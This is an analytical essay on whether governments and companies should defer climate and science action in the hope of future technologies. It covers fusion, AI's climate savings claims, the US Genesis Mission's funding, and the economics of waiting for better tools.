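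The phase-out of chemicals that destroy the ozone layer followed a similar course. DuPont, the largest producer, looked for substitutes in the 1970s but stopped around 1980 because customers wouldn't pay more for them. In 1987 governments agreed under the Montreal Protocol to halve production of the main chemicals by the end of the century. DuPont and its competitors resumed work on substitutes, and governments tightened the deadline as these appeared. Industrial countries ended nearly all production by 1996. Some of the substitutes were powerful greenhouse gases, and in 2016 governments agreed to phase those down too.

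Other rules that counted on future technology failed. In 1990 California ordered large carmakers to make 2% of their 1998 sales zero-emission vehicles, then dropped that stage in 1996 because batteries weren't good enough. In 2007 the US Congress required 16 billion gallons of fuel from grass, wood and other inedible plant matter by 2022. The regulator eventually had to cut the 2022 requirement to 0.63 billion gallons, and most of that was gas from sources such as landfills.

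| Technology | Working version when the policy began? | Who had to buy or use it? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solar panels | Yes, but expensive | Utilities, at guaranteed prices | Much cheaper than forecast |
| Catalytic converters | Yes, but ruined by leaded petrol | Carmakers | A few years late |
| Ozone-safe chemicals | Yes, for many uses | Makers of refrigerators, aerosols and electronics | Ahead of the first deadline |
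| California's electric cars | Yes, but with weak batteries | Carmakers | Missed the first deadline |
| Fuel from inedible plants | Only at small plants | Fuel companies | About 4% of the target |
| Carbon capture | Yes, mostly in gas processing | Usually nobody | Under a quarter of the 2020 goal, six years late |

In the three successes, something already worked, and a government gave companies a reason to buy or use it. Clearly, neither a deadline nor a prototype was enough. The California case shows that even a prototype already on the road can be too far from what buyers need. The size of the product probably mattered too. Manufacturers can keep learning as they make millions of solar panels, but each carbon capture plant is a large construction project with its own geology and neighbours.

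All of these policies used purchases or rules to address the original problem before the technology was ready. These measures also caused the technology to improve.

### Fusion power

Fusion joins light atoms to release energy, as the sun does. It could provide steady power from plentiful fuel, with no carbon dioxide and much less long-lived waste than today's nuclear plants. At a United Nations conference in 1955, the physicist Homi Bhabha predicted that people would learn to control it within two decades.

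No fusion machine has yet supplied electricity to a grid, though experiments have made real progress. In December 2022 the National Ignition Facility in California fired 2.05 megajoules of laser energy at a pellet of fuel and got 3.15 megajoules out. A shot in 2025 produced 8.6 megajoules. But the lasers need around 300 megajoules of electricity per shot, so the facility is still far from a power plant. In 2023 the Joint European Torus in England, which held its fuel with magnets, released 69 megajoules over about five seconds.

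The largest fusion project, the international reactor ITER in France, is years behind schedule. When the partners signed the agreement in 2006, they expected to start the machine in 2016. In 2024 they announced a new schedule, with research operations starting in 2034 and the use of full fusion fuel in 2039. Private companies are moving faster but have also had delays. Commonwealth Fusion Systems first planned to run its SPARC reactor in 2025. By January 2026 it had installed the first of 18 large magnets and hoped to switch the machine on in 2027.

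Fusion researchers fairly object to the old joke that fusion is always 30 years away. A 1976 US government plan set out several levels of funding, and projected a demonstration plant around 1990 at the highest level and none at the lowest. Spending later fell below the lowest level, yet governments kept repeating the promise of fusion without providing the funding it depended on.

In fusion research, AI has mainly helped control the plasma. A tokamak uses magnets to hold a doughnut-shaped plasma, or hot gas, at more than 100 million degrees, and the plasma can change shape within thousandths of a second. In 2022 Google DeepMind and the Swiss Plasma Center trained a neural network in a simulator and let it run all 19 control coils of a real tokamak. It held the plasma in several shapes, including two separate blobs at once. In 2024 a Princeton-led team used AI at a tokamak in San Diego to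 predict a type of instability up to 0.3 seconds ahead and adjust the machine to avoid it.

This is useful because a sudden loss of control can damage a reactor, and engineers can test a new controller in a simulator before trying it on the machine. But a power plant also needs walls that can survive years of neutron bombardment and a way to make its own tritium, a rare form of hydrogen used as fuel. AI might help design both, but someone would still have to build a strong source of fusion neutrons and expose samples to it for years to test the materials.

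### How accurate are long-range forecasts?

In 1967 the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed 100 technical innovations they thought very likely by 2000. Richard Albright had experts grade the list in 2002, and they judged fewer than half of the forecasts correct and on time, but about 80% of those for computers and communications.

Shannon Fye and co-authors graded a much broader collection of technology forecasts in 2013. Short-range forecasts did better than long-range ones, and forecasts based on numerical trends did better than those based on opinion. Experts were relatively good at judging whether something would happen but worse at judging when. Forecasts that came true were about as likely to have set the date too late as too early, so a planner can't correct for the errors by adding ten years to every forecast.

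Forecasts of energy technology costs have mostly been too high. In 2021 Jing Meng and co-authors compared earlier forecasts for six energy technologies with actual costs in 2019. Both experts and statistical models had underestimated progress in almost all of them, but the models' forecasts were closer to the actual costs and reflected the uncertainty better.

Much less evidence exists on the accuracy of forecasts made 20 or more years ahead. Luke Muehlhauser looked for it in 2019 and concluded that most old forecasts are too vague to grade, and that hardly any come with probabilities.

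A writer can support almost any lesson by choosing which cases to include. McLaren and Markusson chose technologies that dominated climate plans and then disappointed. Writers who favour technology-forcing rules tend to choose catalytic converters and the ozone layer, and leave out fuel from grass. People also remember famous failed promises better than obscure ones, and may forget that a successful technology was ever in doubt.

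Researchers can avoid most of this problem by starting from a list made before the results were known. Kazlou and colleagues did so for carbon capture and found that 88% of planned capacity failed. Way and co-authors did so for solar power and found that all 2,905 projections were too pessimistic. Nobody has made such a list for all the technologies that governments have counted on, so there is no reliable figure for how often relying on future technology works.

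## Which present plans already count on AI inventions?

McLaren and Markusson's history of climate promises ends before AI became one of those promises. Some technology executives now expect AI to supply what the world needs to stop global warming. The US government hopes AI will double the productivity of American science within a decade. Whether either hope amounts to deferral depends on what people are putting off, what they expect in return and what they would lose if AI did not deliver it.

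### Schmidt's bet

At a 2024 conference run by a think tank he funds (Disconnect's *Silicon Valley is sacrificing the climate for AI*), Eric Schmidt argued that AI's energy needs would swamp any gains from efficiency (TechSpot). The interviewer then asked whether the world could meet those needs and still reach its climate goals (ITPro's *We're not going to hit the climate goals anyway*). Schmidt answered that the world would miss those goals with or without AI, because people weren't organised enough to meet them, and that he would rather bet on AI than constrain it.

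Schmidt wants to put off limits on AI's energy use. He expects AI to solve "the problem" in return, though he didn't explain how or by when.

Warming depends on the total amount of carbon dioxide people emit, so missing a target by a little does less harm than missing it by a lot. Even if the goal is already lost, as he assumes, the bet is still risky because any extra emissions do more damage.

The better argument for the bet is that data centers emit fairly little. The International Energy Agency expects them to cause about 350 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year by 2035, or 1% of what the world now emits by burning fuel. Ten years at that rate would warm the planet by less than two thousandths of a degree. If letting data centers grow freely gave AI even a 2% chance of eliminating half of the world's emissions, the bet would, on average, prevent more emissions than the data centers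 caused.

However, that holds only if AI's chance depends on the growth of data centers. Data centers use most of their electricity for things other than energy research. A government could make them pay for clean power, or tax their emissions, and still leave plenty of computing for designing batteries. Schmidt omits this option when he presents the choice as betting on AI or constraining it.

His proposed solution also doesn't match the problem he describes. If the world is missing its goals because governments and companies are disorganised, they would also struggle to put a new invention to use. The invention would have to be so cheap that people adopted it without much help. This has happened with solar panels in some places, but only after decades of subsidies.

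In *Eric Schmidt's Risky Bet on AI and Climate Change*, the AI researcher Gary Marcus points out that Schmidt has a large financial stake in AI. He also objects that nearly all of AI's promised benefits were still unrealized when he wrote. The mathematical results of 2026 weaken that objection, but it still mostly holds for clean energy.

If the bet fails, the world is left with the extra emissions and the equipment that produces them. The IEA estimates that 15 to 27 gigawatts of gas power could be running at data center sites by 2030, according to Eco-Business' *AI's energy appetite is outpacing deployment of AI-based climate solutions*. Owners will want to keep using those plants long after it is clear whether AI solved the problem. The loss would be much bigger if governments applied Schmidt's reasoning to the other 99% of emissions.

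### Savings from tools that already exist

The IEA's *AI and climate change* compares data center emissions with the emissions AI might prevent. An article by IEA authors in *RiEnergia* gives the figure for fast growth.

| Source of emissions or savings | Million tonnes of CO2 a year |
|---|---|
| Data centers now | 180 |
| Data centers in 2035, main scenario | about 350 |
| Data centers in 2035, fast growth | up to 500 |
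| Savings in 2035 if existing AI tools spread widely | 1,400 |
| Savings from new AI inventions | no estimate |
| All burning of fuel in 2024 | 35,000 |

The IEA's 1,400 million tonnes would come from ordinary improvements, such as using AI to find methane leaks in satellite data, choose better routes for vehicles and adjust the heating in large buildings, which saves around 10% of their energy. The IEA deliberately left out any breakthroughs that AI might make in the next decade. So its estimate applies to deploying current AI and can't support a plan that needs AI to invent something.

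To cancel out data center emissions, the existing tools would have to achieve a quarter of their potential savings in the main scenario, or a little over a third if data centers grow fast. But the IEA warns that nothing is currently driving widespread adoption and that the total effect could be marginal. AI could also undo some of its own savings. For instance, people may stop taking the train if self-driving cars are pleasant enough.

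The agency's 2026 update found that adoption was still slow. Eco-Business reports that energy companies told the agency they lacked digital skills and usable data. Electricity use by AI-focused data centers rose 50% in 2025, but the forecast for total data center use in 2030 has hardly changed since the previous year, partly because data center builders are waiting for transformers, gas turbines and grid connections (IEA's *Key questions on energy and AI* (2026)).

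Even complete success would save only about 4% of today's emissions from fuel. The IEA article in RiEnergia concludes that people have exaggerated both the fear that AI will greatly worsen climate change and the hope that it will solve the problem alone. It adds that only 2% of the money raised by energy start-ups has gone to companies focused on AI. If investors expected AI to invent the missing energy technologies soon, that share might be higher, although a battery company can use AI without advertising it.

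In a more optimistic estimate from 2025, the economist Nicholas Stern and co-authors calculated that AI could cut greenhouse gas emissions from electricity, meat and dairy, and cars by 3.2 to 5.4 billion tonnes a year by 2035, compared with emissions of 0.4 to 1.6 billion tonnes from data centers. The estimate includes both better use of existing technology and new products. The reductions in electricity emissions come largely from getting more power out of wind and solar farms. The reductions in food emissions depend on AI helping to develop meat and milk substitutes that people want to buy.

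Food also accounts for nearly all of the uncertainty, with savings of 0.9 to 3 billion tonnes. AI might well help design a better protein, but the estimate also depends on how many people change what they eat within ten years. Stern and co-authors argue that governments would have to steer AI towards these uses, so their figure describes what could happen with good policy and is a poor reason for governments to do less.

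### How good is the evidence for the savings?

Joshi (2026), in *The AI Climate Hoax*, checked what companies and institutions cite when they claim that AI will help the climate. Joshi, a clean-energy analyst, collected 154 written claims from eight prominent sources and classified each by the kind of AI and the evidence given:

| Evidence cited | Share of claims |
|---|---|
| Published academic work | 26% |
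| Company publications | 29% |
| Media, charities, institutions or unpublished papers | 8% |
| None | 36% |

Some of the cited evidence was very weak. Google had repeatedly claimed that AI could cut world emissions by 5 to 10% by 2030. Joshi traced the figure to a consulting firm's 2021 blog post, which based it on experience with clients. In its 2025 environmental report, Google also counted 6 million tonnes of emissions avoided by rooftop solar projects that used its mapping tool. That figure covered all the emissions the panels avoided, even when people would have installed them without the tool. The IEA's claim that AI can prevent up to half of building-material waste traced back to the website of a company that sells construction estimates.

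Campaign groups, including Beyond Fossil Fuels, backed the review, and they oppose the gas plants that companies are building for AI. Its language is often stronger than its findings justify. But Joshi published the full list of claims, so anyone who suspects bias can check them.

The small number of sources is a more serious limit. Four of the eight came from Microsoft or one of its executives, and two were chapters of the same IEA report, so the percentages describe a few influential documents, not all writing on AI and climate. Joshi also considered only written claims and left out the modelling behind the largest estimates, such as Stern's. The review can therefore show that many of the examples are poorly supported, but it doesn't test whether the totals are right.

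A claim without evidence may still be true. Suppose, to use made-up numbers, that half of 200 claims are true, and that 30% of the true ones and 20% of the false ones come with cited research. That leaves 70 true and 80 false claims uncited, so an uncited claim still has a 47% chance of being true. A missing citation is stronger evidence against a claim when support would be easy to produce. For example, a cruise line that has cut its fuel use by 5% can show its fuel bills. If 80% of the true claims of this kind and 20% of the false ones came with evidence, a claim without any would have only a 20% chance of being true.

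A building owner can reasonably try an unproven heating controller, because it is cheap and the owner can tell from next year's bills whether it works. But a government shouldn't count on the hoped-for savings when deciding how much to cut emissions by other means.

Joshi also found that 150 of the 154 claims concerned "traditional" AI, such as programs that forecast wind or recognise objects in images. Only four concerned general chatbots, which belong to the kind of AI responsible for much of the growth in energy use. So it is misleading to defend a new data center for chatbots by pointing to a program that finds methane leaks.

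The distinction is less useful for inventions. General language models now choose materials and, in Argonne's case, run simulations, so the AI that eventually invents a better battery may well be the kind that uses a lot of electricity. Joshi's categories also count automated laboratories and models that generate chemical structures as traditional. So far, AI agents have mostly produced candidates and calculations for clean energy, and they have not produced a finished technology that could offset a data center's emissions.

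### The Genesis Mission

The US government's plan for science is much more detailed than Schmidt's remark. President Trump launched the Genesis Mission by executive order in November 2025 and put the Department of Energy in charge. The department runs 17 national laboratories and is a major funder of physics and materials research. The mission aims to double the productivity and impact of American research within ten years.

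*Picking the Right Challenges for Genesis Mission*, from the Institute for Progress (IFP), describes the two parts of the plan. IFP is a Washington think tank that broadly supports the mission. One part is a shared platform of data, AI models, supercomputers and self-driving laboratories, and the other is a list of 26 challenges. Some challenges call for inventions, such as materials designed to have particular properties. Others would make existing work faster, for example by speeding up permits or digitising 80 years of paper records on nuclear research.

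The money comes from several places, and some of these amounts probably overlap:

| Money | Amount | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Department awards, mainly for the platform | $320 million | Announced December 2025 |
| Department awards for research teams | Over $250 million | Announced July 2026 |
| Commitments by about 15 federal agencies | Over $5 billion | Announced July 2026 |
| Computing, AI access and other help from industry | $2.5 billion | Pledged by November 2026 |
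| White House request for an AI and quantum office | $1.2 billion | Rejected by both chambers of Congress |
| Senate committee's draft for 2027 | About $468 million | Undecided |

Zhang (2025), in *Genesis Mission Starting to Take Shape*, reported the December awards, which went largely to national laboratories. The July figure for research teams is from the American Institute of Physics (AIP). The other figures are from Wilkinson (2026), in *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*. Some of the industry contribution is in kind, such as the $40 million of AI use and cloud computing in Google's share.

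In July the department chose 278 research projects from more than 5,000 applications (Stan 2026, *White House steers $5 billion toward AI research*). The smaller awards pay $500,000 to $750,000 for nine months of work, and the larger ones $6 million to $15 million over three years (Granted AI, *The DOE's AI Pivot Is Starving Traditional Research*). In its first year, the mission has produced teams and infrastructure. Even a nine-month project chosen in July can't finish before April 2027, so it is too early to expect inventions from these projects.

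### Who pays for it?

The White House has twice asked Congress to cut the Energy Department's Office of Science, which funds most of the department's basic research. For 2026 it proposed a 14% cut, from $8.24 billion to $7.09 billion, according to the department's *FY 2026 Office of Science Budget in Brief*. Congress refused and instead provided about $8.4 billion. *DOE Proposes Boosts for Supercomputers, Cuts to Research* (Zhang, 2026) reports that the White House asked for $7.14 billion for 2027. Congress had not settled the 2027 budget by early December, and a temporary measure was keeping the department at 2026 levels until 11 December.

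The proposed cuts would fall partly on research that AI depends on. The 2027 request would cut Basic Energy Sciences, which funds much of the department's materials research, by 20%, and biological and environmental research by 54%. It would also close a facility that measures clouds and sunlight in the atmosphere. AI weather models became so good because meteorologists had spent decades collecting such measurements. A government that wants similar success in other fields would normally collect more data.

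AI is not to blame for all of this, however. The White House proposed the 14% cut months before it launched the Genesis Mission, and gave other reasons for the later request, such as wanting to end climate research. These budget documents include no claim that AI will replace the missing scientists.

The stronger evidence of displacement comes from nuclear physics. Congress gave the field a record $866 million for 2026, 5% more than the year before. Yet in a March 2026 letter to Congress, *Support for research in nuclear physics*, the Division of Nuclear Physics wrote that researchers had heard most of their research budgets would fall by a third. The physicists warned that over a third of university research groups would lose their funding. They thought the cuts were happening because the department was giving priority to running its accelerators and because Congress had given the Genesis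 Mission no money of its own.

Almeida (2026) reports in *The DOE Is Going All-In on AI* that Genesis was expected to take another 10% from each Office of Science program. Almeida writes for a company that sells help with grant applications, so the claim needs better confirmation. The article also reports that nuclear physics grants had already fallen 18% to about $196 million, and that accelerators and other facilities were taking more than half of the field's budget. If that is right, Genesis worsened the shortage of grant money but didn't cause all of it.

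Darío Gil, the department's under secretary for science and head of the mission, disputed reports in November that his office was diverting research funds to Genesis (Zhang (2026), in *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*). IFP's findings partly support both sides. It found that most of the mission's early money came from the department's regular budget, and when a budget is fixed, new projects leave less for others. But it also found that the challenges draw largely on existing laboratory projects, and renaming a project doesn't take funds from others. To settle the dispute, the department would have to publish which grants it ended or reduced, and which Genesis awards used the money.

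Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told a House committee that the $5 billion pledged for AI in government-backed research would come from the National Science Foundation, NASA and other agencies, and that total federal research funding would fall in 2027 (Kovac 2026, *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research*). Senators have since proposed modest increases for the foundation and for NASA's science programs, but the House has not (McKenzie 2026, *Senate Science Funding Proposals Revealed*).

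In the clearest proposed trade, the White House wanted to take $1.2 billion from regional hydrogen projects that Congress had already funded and give it to the AI and quantum office, mainly for three supercomputers. Whether or not hydrogen was a good use of the money, this would have moved it from deploying an energy technology to computers that might help invent one. Both chambers rejected the request.

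### How would anyone measure a doubling?

Doubling the productivity of science is a vague goal unless the department says how it measures productivity. If it counts papers, AI could double the number within a few years without producing any useful inventions. Narayanan and Kapoor's history of scientific publishing shows that the number of papers is a poor measure of progress.

Economists could instead use Bloom's measure of progress per researcher. It fell twentyfold between 1930 and 2020, or 3.3% a year, and at that rate it would fall another 28% in ten years. To double it from today's level by then, AI would have to make researchers about 2.8 times as productive as they would otherwise be. Research also takes years to affect the economy, so most of the evidence would arrive after the ten years were up.

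IFP recommends that the department measure specific results and announce, for example, how much cheaper it aims to make electricity or nuclear cleanup. Only four of the 26 challenges have a measurable target in IFP's summaries. One of these aims to at least halve the time it takes to deliver a nuclear reactor and to cut operating costs by more than 50%, and another to improve the cost and reliability of electricity by at least 10%. The fusion challenge, by contrast, is to "accelerate" development and shorten innovation cycles, so even a small improvement could count as success.

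IFP also thinks 26 challenges are too many. The executive order compares the mission to the Manhattan Project, which had one goal. A shorter list would give each challenge more money and make failure easier to see, though the national laboratories that lost out would complain to their members of Congress.

Even if a target is well chosen, meeting it doesn't show what AI contributed. Reactor construction, for example, might speed up because Congress simplified the permits. The department could learn more by following the applicants it narrowly rejected in July. If the teams that barely qualified later solve their problems much faster than similar teams among those rejected, the funding probably helped. The department would also need to give some comparable teams ordinary grants to separate the effect of AI from the effect of having more money.

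Good measurement matters because the gains have to make up for any research the mission displaces. Suppose the government cut other research by 14%, and AI steadily raised the productivity of all the remaining research, doubling it over ten years. Annual output would return to its old level in a little over two years, and further gains would make up the total loss in a little over four. If AI added nothing, the country would lose 14% of its research every year. Restoring the budget later wouldn't immediately undo the damage, because a university group that loses its funding also loses its students and often its equipment.

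### Why needing a breakthrough is no reason to expect one

The internet-politics scholar Dave Karpf objects to a kind of reasoning that he finds in much of Silicon Valley. An investor starts by assuming that human-level AI will arrive within ten years. It will need a huge amount of electricity, so there must be a breakthrough in fusion, and the investor puts money into fusion companies. Karpf thinks this is reasonable for people who can afford to lose a bet. He objects when governments treat the breakthrough as something that will happen because the story requires it. (He writes of "cold fusion", but the fusion companies that Altman has backed work on the hot kind.)

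Karpf also distrusts the prediction because it is so convenient, promising a machine just in time to solve problems that look politically impossible. AI may eventually do much of the work of air traffic controllers, he says, but that would be a terrible reason to get rid of them now. He grants that such technologies are plausible over centuries. Science can produce miracles, he argues, "but not on any set deadline".

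Karpf is right that a need is not evidence that something will meet it. MIT's target price for multi-day storage gave engineers a goal but no reason to believe that an iron-air battery would meet it.

A need can still make an invention more likely if people act on it, as governments did with Covid-19 vaccines and catalytic converters. A forecaster should therefore look at the money, trials and rules that a need has produced. Fusion has lacked that support for much of its history, which is one reason it is late.

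A convenient forecast deserves a closer check, especially when the forecaster sells AI, but it can still be correct. The heads of AI companies had a financial motive to be optimistic about recent AI progress, but Todd found that they were more accurate than most of their critics. Their record on AI is weak evidence that their forecasts for fusion are accurate, because they have had no comparable success there.

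### When is it investment?

The best defense of the Genesis Mission against the charge of deferral is that the government is already paying people to build research tools, some of which would be useful even if advanced AI never arrived. A well-organised set of measurements on battery materials, for example, also helps human chemists. On this view, the government can fund research without neglecting present needs. CSIS's *The Genesis Mission* adds that China is competing strongly in batteries, nuclear power and AI for science, so a slow American effort would have its own drawbacks.

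Asad Ramzanali, a former White House science official, writes in Tech Policy Press' *Trump's $293 Million Bet to Supercharge Science Faces Spending Headwinds* that he wants the Energy Department's Genesis Mission to be part of a larger research portfolio, not a substitute for other agencies' work. The Institute for Progress also wants ordinary research to continue, partly because AI depends on it. The collection of protein structures that Google DeepMind used to train AlphaFold began at Brookhaven, one of the department's own laboratories, decades before anyone could have used it to train AI.

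The $468 million in the Senate committee's draft would therefore be an investment if Congress added it to a stable science budget. If the department had to end nuclear physics grants to fund it, part of it would be deferral, because the country would give up research now in the hope that AI would more than replace it later. That might still be a good trade, but the government would have to show that the tools work before the research groups disappear.

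Schmidt's bet can pass the same test. A technology company could pay for new clean power for its data centers and still spend as much as it likes on AI for energy research. It would then be investing in a solution without imposing more emissions on others in the meantime.

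## When does it pay to wait for a better tool?

Waiting for a better tool is sometimes the quickest way to finish a job, even if nobody does any work in the meantime. The clearest case is a long computer calculation. In *The Effects of Moore's Law and Slacking on Large Computations* (1999), Gottbrath, Bailin and colleagues assumed that the computing speed a fixed budget can buy doubles every 18 months, a version of Moore's law. They say they wrote the paper in two days, but its mathematics is sound.

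### A 52-month calculation

Suppose a calculation would take t months on a computer that a scientist buys today. If the scientist waits w months before buying, the new machine is 2^(w/18) times as fast, so

total time = w + t × 2^(−w/18)

Each extra month of waiting adds a month to the wait and cuts the running time by about a twenty-sixth (exactly ln 2 / 18, from differentiating the formula). That cut is more than a month only if the calculation takes more than 26 months, so a shorter job finishes sooner if it starts at once.

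With a longer job, the scientist should wait until a new computer could finish it in 26 months. A 52-month job reaches that point once computer speed has doubled, which takes 18 months. The calculation then runs for 26 months and finishes in month 44, eight months sooner than if the scientist had started immediately.

| Time on today's computer | Best wait | Running time | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
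| 20 months | None | 20 months | 20 months |
| 52 months | 18 months | 26 months | 44 months |
| 104 months | 36 months | 26 months | 62 months |
| 208 months | 54 months | 26 months | 80 months |

The timing doesn't have to be exact. The scientist could wait about 41 months before starting the 52-month job and still finish no later than by starting today.

AI companies face the same problem when they plan a training run, the long computation that produces a new model. If tools get g times better each year, the longest job worth starting now takes 1/ln(g) years. Epoch AI estimates that chips improve 1.35-fold a year for the same money and training methods improve threefold. Combined, these gains are about fourfold a year, so runs longer than about 8.6 months are inefficient, though the limit could be anywhere from 6 to 14 months. If only the chips improved, the limit would be about 40 months.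 *The longest training run* (Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2022) gave an earlier estimate of 14 to 15 months.

### Ships that overtake each other

Kennedy's *Interstellar Travel* (2006) applied similar reasoning to a voyage to Barnard's Star, six light years away. According to the space blog Centauri Dreams, the trip would take 12,000 years at 150 kilometres per second, about ten times the speed of the New Horizons probe. If the top speed doubles every century, a ship that leaves in 300 years would overtake one that leaves today and arrive 1,800 years from now. According to the passage in Futility Closet's *The Incentive Trap* (2020), the best time to leave is in about 635 years, when the trip would take 145 years. A ship that leaves in 1,000 years would be much faster but would arrive more than two centuries after the one that leaves in 635.

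The answer depends heavily on how fast the tool is improving. Heller (2017), in *Relativistic Generalization of the Incentive Trap of Interstellar Travel*, found that the top speed of vehicles had doubled about every 15 years since the first steam locomotive. At that rate, the earliest possible arrival at Barnard's Star would be about 160 years from now instead of 780. Heller doesn't claim the trend will continue, and it can't continue forever, because a ship travelling at more than half the speed of light can't double its speed.

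Kennedy also thought it irrational to delay a voyage in the hope of a breakthrough. He argued that growth comes from so many fields that one discovery rarely changes the overall rate. Optimists about AI expect it to change that rate. If they are right, they can't use the wait calculation to work out how long to wait, because it requires a known rate of improvement.

### Where the calculation breaks down

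The case for waiting relies on four assumptions:

- Improvement is steady and certain.
- It continues even if everyone waits.
- Delay does no harm.
- Anyone who starts now has to finish with today's tool.

*Simulations* (2012), a paper on the pitfalls of computer modelling, warns that Moore's law is only an extrapolation and will fail at some point. If computers stopped improving just as the scientist began the 18-month wait, the job would finish in month 70 instead of month 52. Waiting would save eight months if the improvement came and lose 18 if it didn't, so on average it would save time only if the improvement was at least 69% likely.

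Waiting can also keep a tool from improving. One reader of Centauri Dreams points out that if everyone put off buying computers until next year's model, sales would collapse and there would be no money to develop that model. One utility can wait for cheaper iron-air batteries without affecting their price, but if every utility waits, the price may not fall. AI is less vulnerable to this because AI companies have plenty of customers who use it for other purposes.

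A half-finished calculation is usually useless, so only the finishing date matters. Each part of a system that protects against blackouts or pollution helps as soon as it is in place, so the damage done before the job is finished matters too. Suppose a job takes 52 months and steadily reduces some damage to zero. Starting now allows the equivalent of 26 months of full damage. Waiting 18 months for a tool that doubles the speed of the work finishes the job eight months sooner but allows the equivalent of 31 months of full damage, 18 during the wait and 13 during the work.

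Finally, people can often change tools partway through. In *The Lazy Tyranny of the Wait Calculation*, published on One Useful Thing, the business professor Ethan Mollick describes spending years on games that teach business skills before chatbots made much of the work unnecessary. "We could have waited," he writes, though he adds that he could not have got an AI to help develop a game without that experience. One reader objects that a project already under way can switch to a new AI model, whereas a starship crew can't change engines in flight.

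Suppose a battery programme needs ten years of research, and in five years advanced AI arrives and makes research ten times as fast. A team that waits for the AI finishes after six years. A team that starts now has done half the work when the AI arrives, and finishes after five and a half. Finishing six months earlier may not justify five years of salaries. But if the AI never arrives, the team that started now finishes after ten years, and the team that waited five years finishes after fifteen.

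### How likely does the tool have to be?

A missing invention is less like a steady trend than like a single event: when a region needs it, it is either available or not. Suppose a region could protect itself against windless weeks now, using equipment already on sale, at a cost of C. If it waits for a better tool instead, there are two possible outcomes:

- **The tool arrives in time.** The region pays a lower price, c, but suffers damage D during the delay.
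- **The tool doesn't arrive in time.** The region buys existing equipment after all, at a cost of C′, and suffers damage D′.

D′ is usually larger than D, because the region first has to realise that the tool isn't coming. If p is the probability that the tool arrives, waiting costs an average of p(c + D) + (1 − p)(C′ + D′). That is less than C when

p > (C′ + D′ − C) / (C′ + D′ − c − D)

Suppose C and C′ are $100 million, c is $20 million, D is $30 million and D′ is $80 million. If the tool arrives, waiting costs the region $50 million in total, which is $50 million less than acting now. If it doesn't, waiting costs $180 million, which is $80 million more. Waiting therefore pays only if the probability of success is above the threshold of 80/130, or about 62%.

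The threshold rises with the damage the region suffers if the tool never comes:

| D′ | Waiting pays if the tool's probability is above |
|---|---|
| $30 million | 38% |
| $80 million | 62% |
| $200 million | 80% |
| $500 million | 91% |

These numbers are made up, and C′ need not equal C. Existing equipment may get cheaper, or the region may have to pay extra to buy in a hurry. If C′ were $150 million, the 62% threshold would rise to 72%. If the delay did $80 million of damage even when the tool arrived, waiting would save nothing, no matter how likely the tool was to arrive.

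The probability in the rule is the chance that the tool is deployed in time, which was only 27% for the $20 battery in the earlier example. At those odds, waiting would cost the region $145 million on average, compared with $100 million for acting now.

People can sometimes agree on whether to wait without agreeing on the probability. If D′ is $500 million, an optimist who puts the chance at 80% and a sceptic who puts it at 20% should both act, so they don't need to settle whether advanced AI will arrive in 2027 or 2050. If D′ is $80 million, their disagreement matters, because the optimist should wait and the sceptic should act.

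### Waiting in order to learn

While it waits, the region might also learn that it needs less protection than it thought. Economists use the term "option value" for the value of keeping a choice open until more is known. Option value can favour either waiting or acting, depending on which has consequences that people can't undo.

*Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment* (Pindyck, 1990) describes a factory that costs $800 and makes one widget a year for ever. A widget sells for $100 now, but next year the price will change permanently to either $150 or $50, with equal odds. At an interest rate of 10%, building now gives an expected profit of $300 in today's money. If the owner waits a year and builds only if the price has risen, the expected profit is $386. Waiting is worth $86 more because an owner who builds now can't get the $800 back if the price falls. If the factory cost less than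 $642, the income lost by waiting would outweigh this benefit, and the owner should build at once. Avinash Dixit and Pindyck developed this approach in a 1994 textbook.

Arrow and Fisher had already applied the idea to irreversible damage in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974). Suppose a valley will be worth $60 million to the next generation if people develop it now. If it stays wild, it will be worth either nothing or $100 million, with equal odds. That averages $50 million, which is less than the developed valley is worth. But people who inherit the valley intact can find out what it is worth wild before they choose. They will develop it if the answer is nothing and preserve it if the answer is $100 million, for an average of $80 million. Preserving the valley for now is therefore worth $20 million more to the next generation than developing it, and people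 should develop it now only if the early income exceeds that.

Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, showed that the two approaches are mathematically equivalent. In both, waiting has option value only if people learn something useful and can still act on it. A region that waits ten years for a better battery without testing any may gain little from the delay.

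Many environmental decisions involve both irreversible spending and irreversible harm. Pindyck (2001), in *Optimal Timing Problems in Environmental Economics*, considers a policy that would cost an unrecoverable $2 billion and prevent 300,000 tons of pollution a year. Each ton does $20 of damage for every year it remains. In ten years, the annual damage per ton will change to $10 or $30, with equal odds. The government could wait until then and adopt the policy only if the damage is $30.

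Ordinary cost-benefit analysis favours adopting the policy now, because its benefits exceed its costs by $500 million. But if 2% of the pollution disappears naturally each year, waiting is better by $87 million, because the government has an even chance of never having to spend the $2 billion. If only 1% disappears each year, the harm is harder to reverse and acting now is better by $162 million. Pindyck puts the rate for greenhouse gases at about 0.5%. With that rate and his other numbers unchanged, acting now would be better by about $330 million.

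More uncertainty about the damage can make waiting more attractive. If the damage will be either $0 or $40 instead of $10 or $30, and 2% of the pollution disappears each year, waiting is better by $506 million. The government would have more reason to regret spending $2 billion if the pollution turned out to be harmless, while in the worst case, though it is now worse, it would adopt the policy anyway. This reasoning fails if the damage could pass a point during those ten years after which the policy no longer works.

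*Opposing Irreversibilities and Tipping Point Uncertainty* notes that irreversible costs often have a larger effect than irreversible environmental damage. So a planner has to weigh permanent harm against the money that acting now would tie up.

### How a hedge changes the answer

The region can also wait and buy a hedge. Suppose it can spend $10 million on keeping old gas plants in working order, which reduces D′ from $80 million to $30 million and, for simplicity, changes nothing else. The average costs are then, in millions of dollars:

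| Chance that the tool arrives | Act now | Wait | Wait with the hedge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 100 | 128 | 108 |
| 60% | 100 | 102 | 92 |
| 70% | 100 | 89 | 84 |
| 90% | 100 | 63 | 68 |

The region should act now if the chance is below 50%, wait with the hedge if it is between 50% and 80%, and wait without the hedge if it is above 80%. At 60%, waiting is best only because of the hedge, so people who want to wait for AI have a good reason to support backups.

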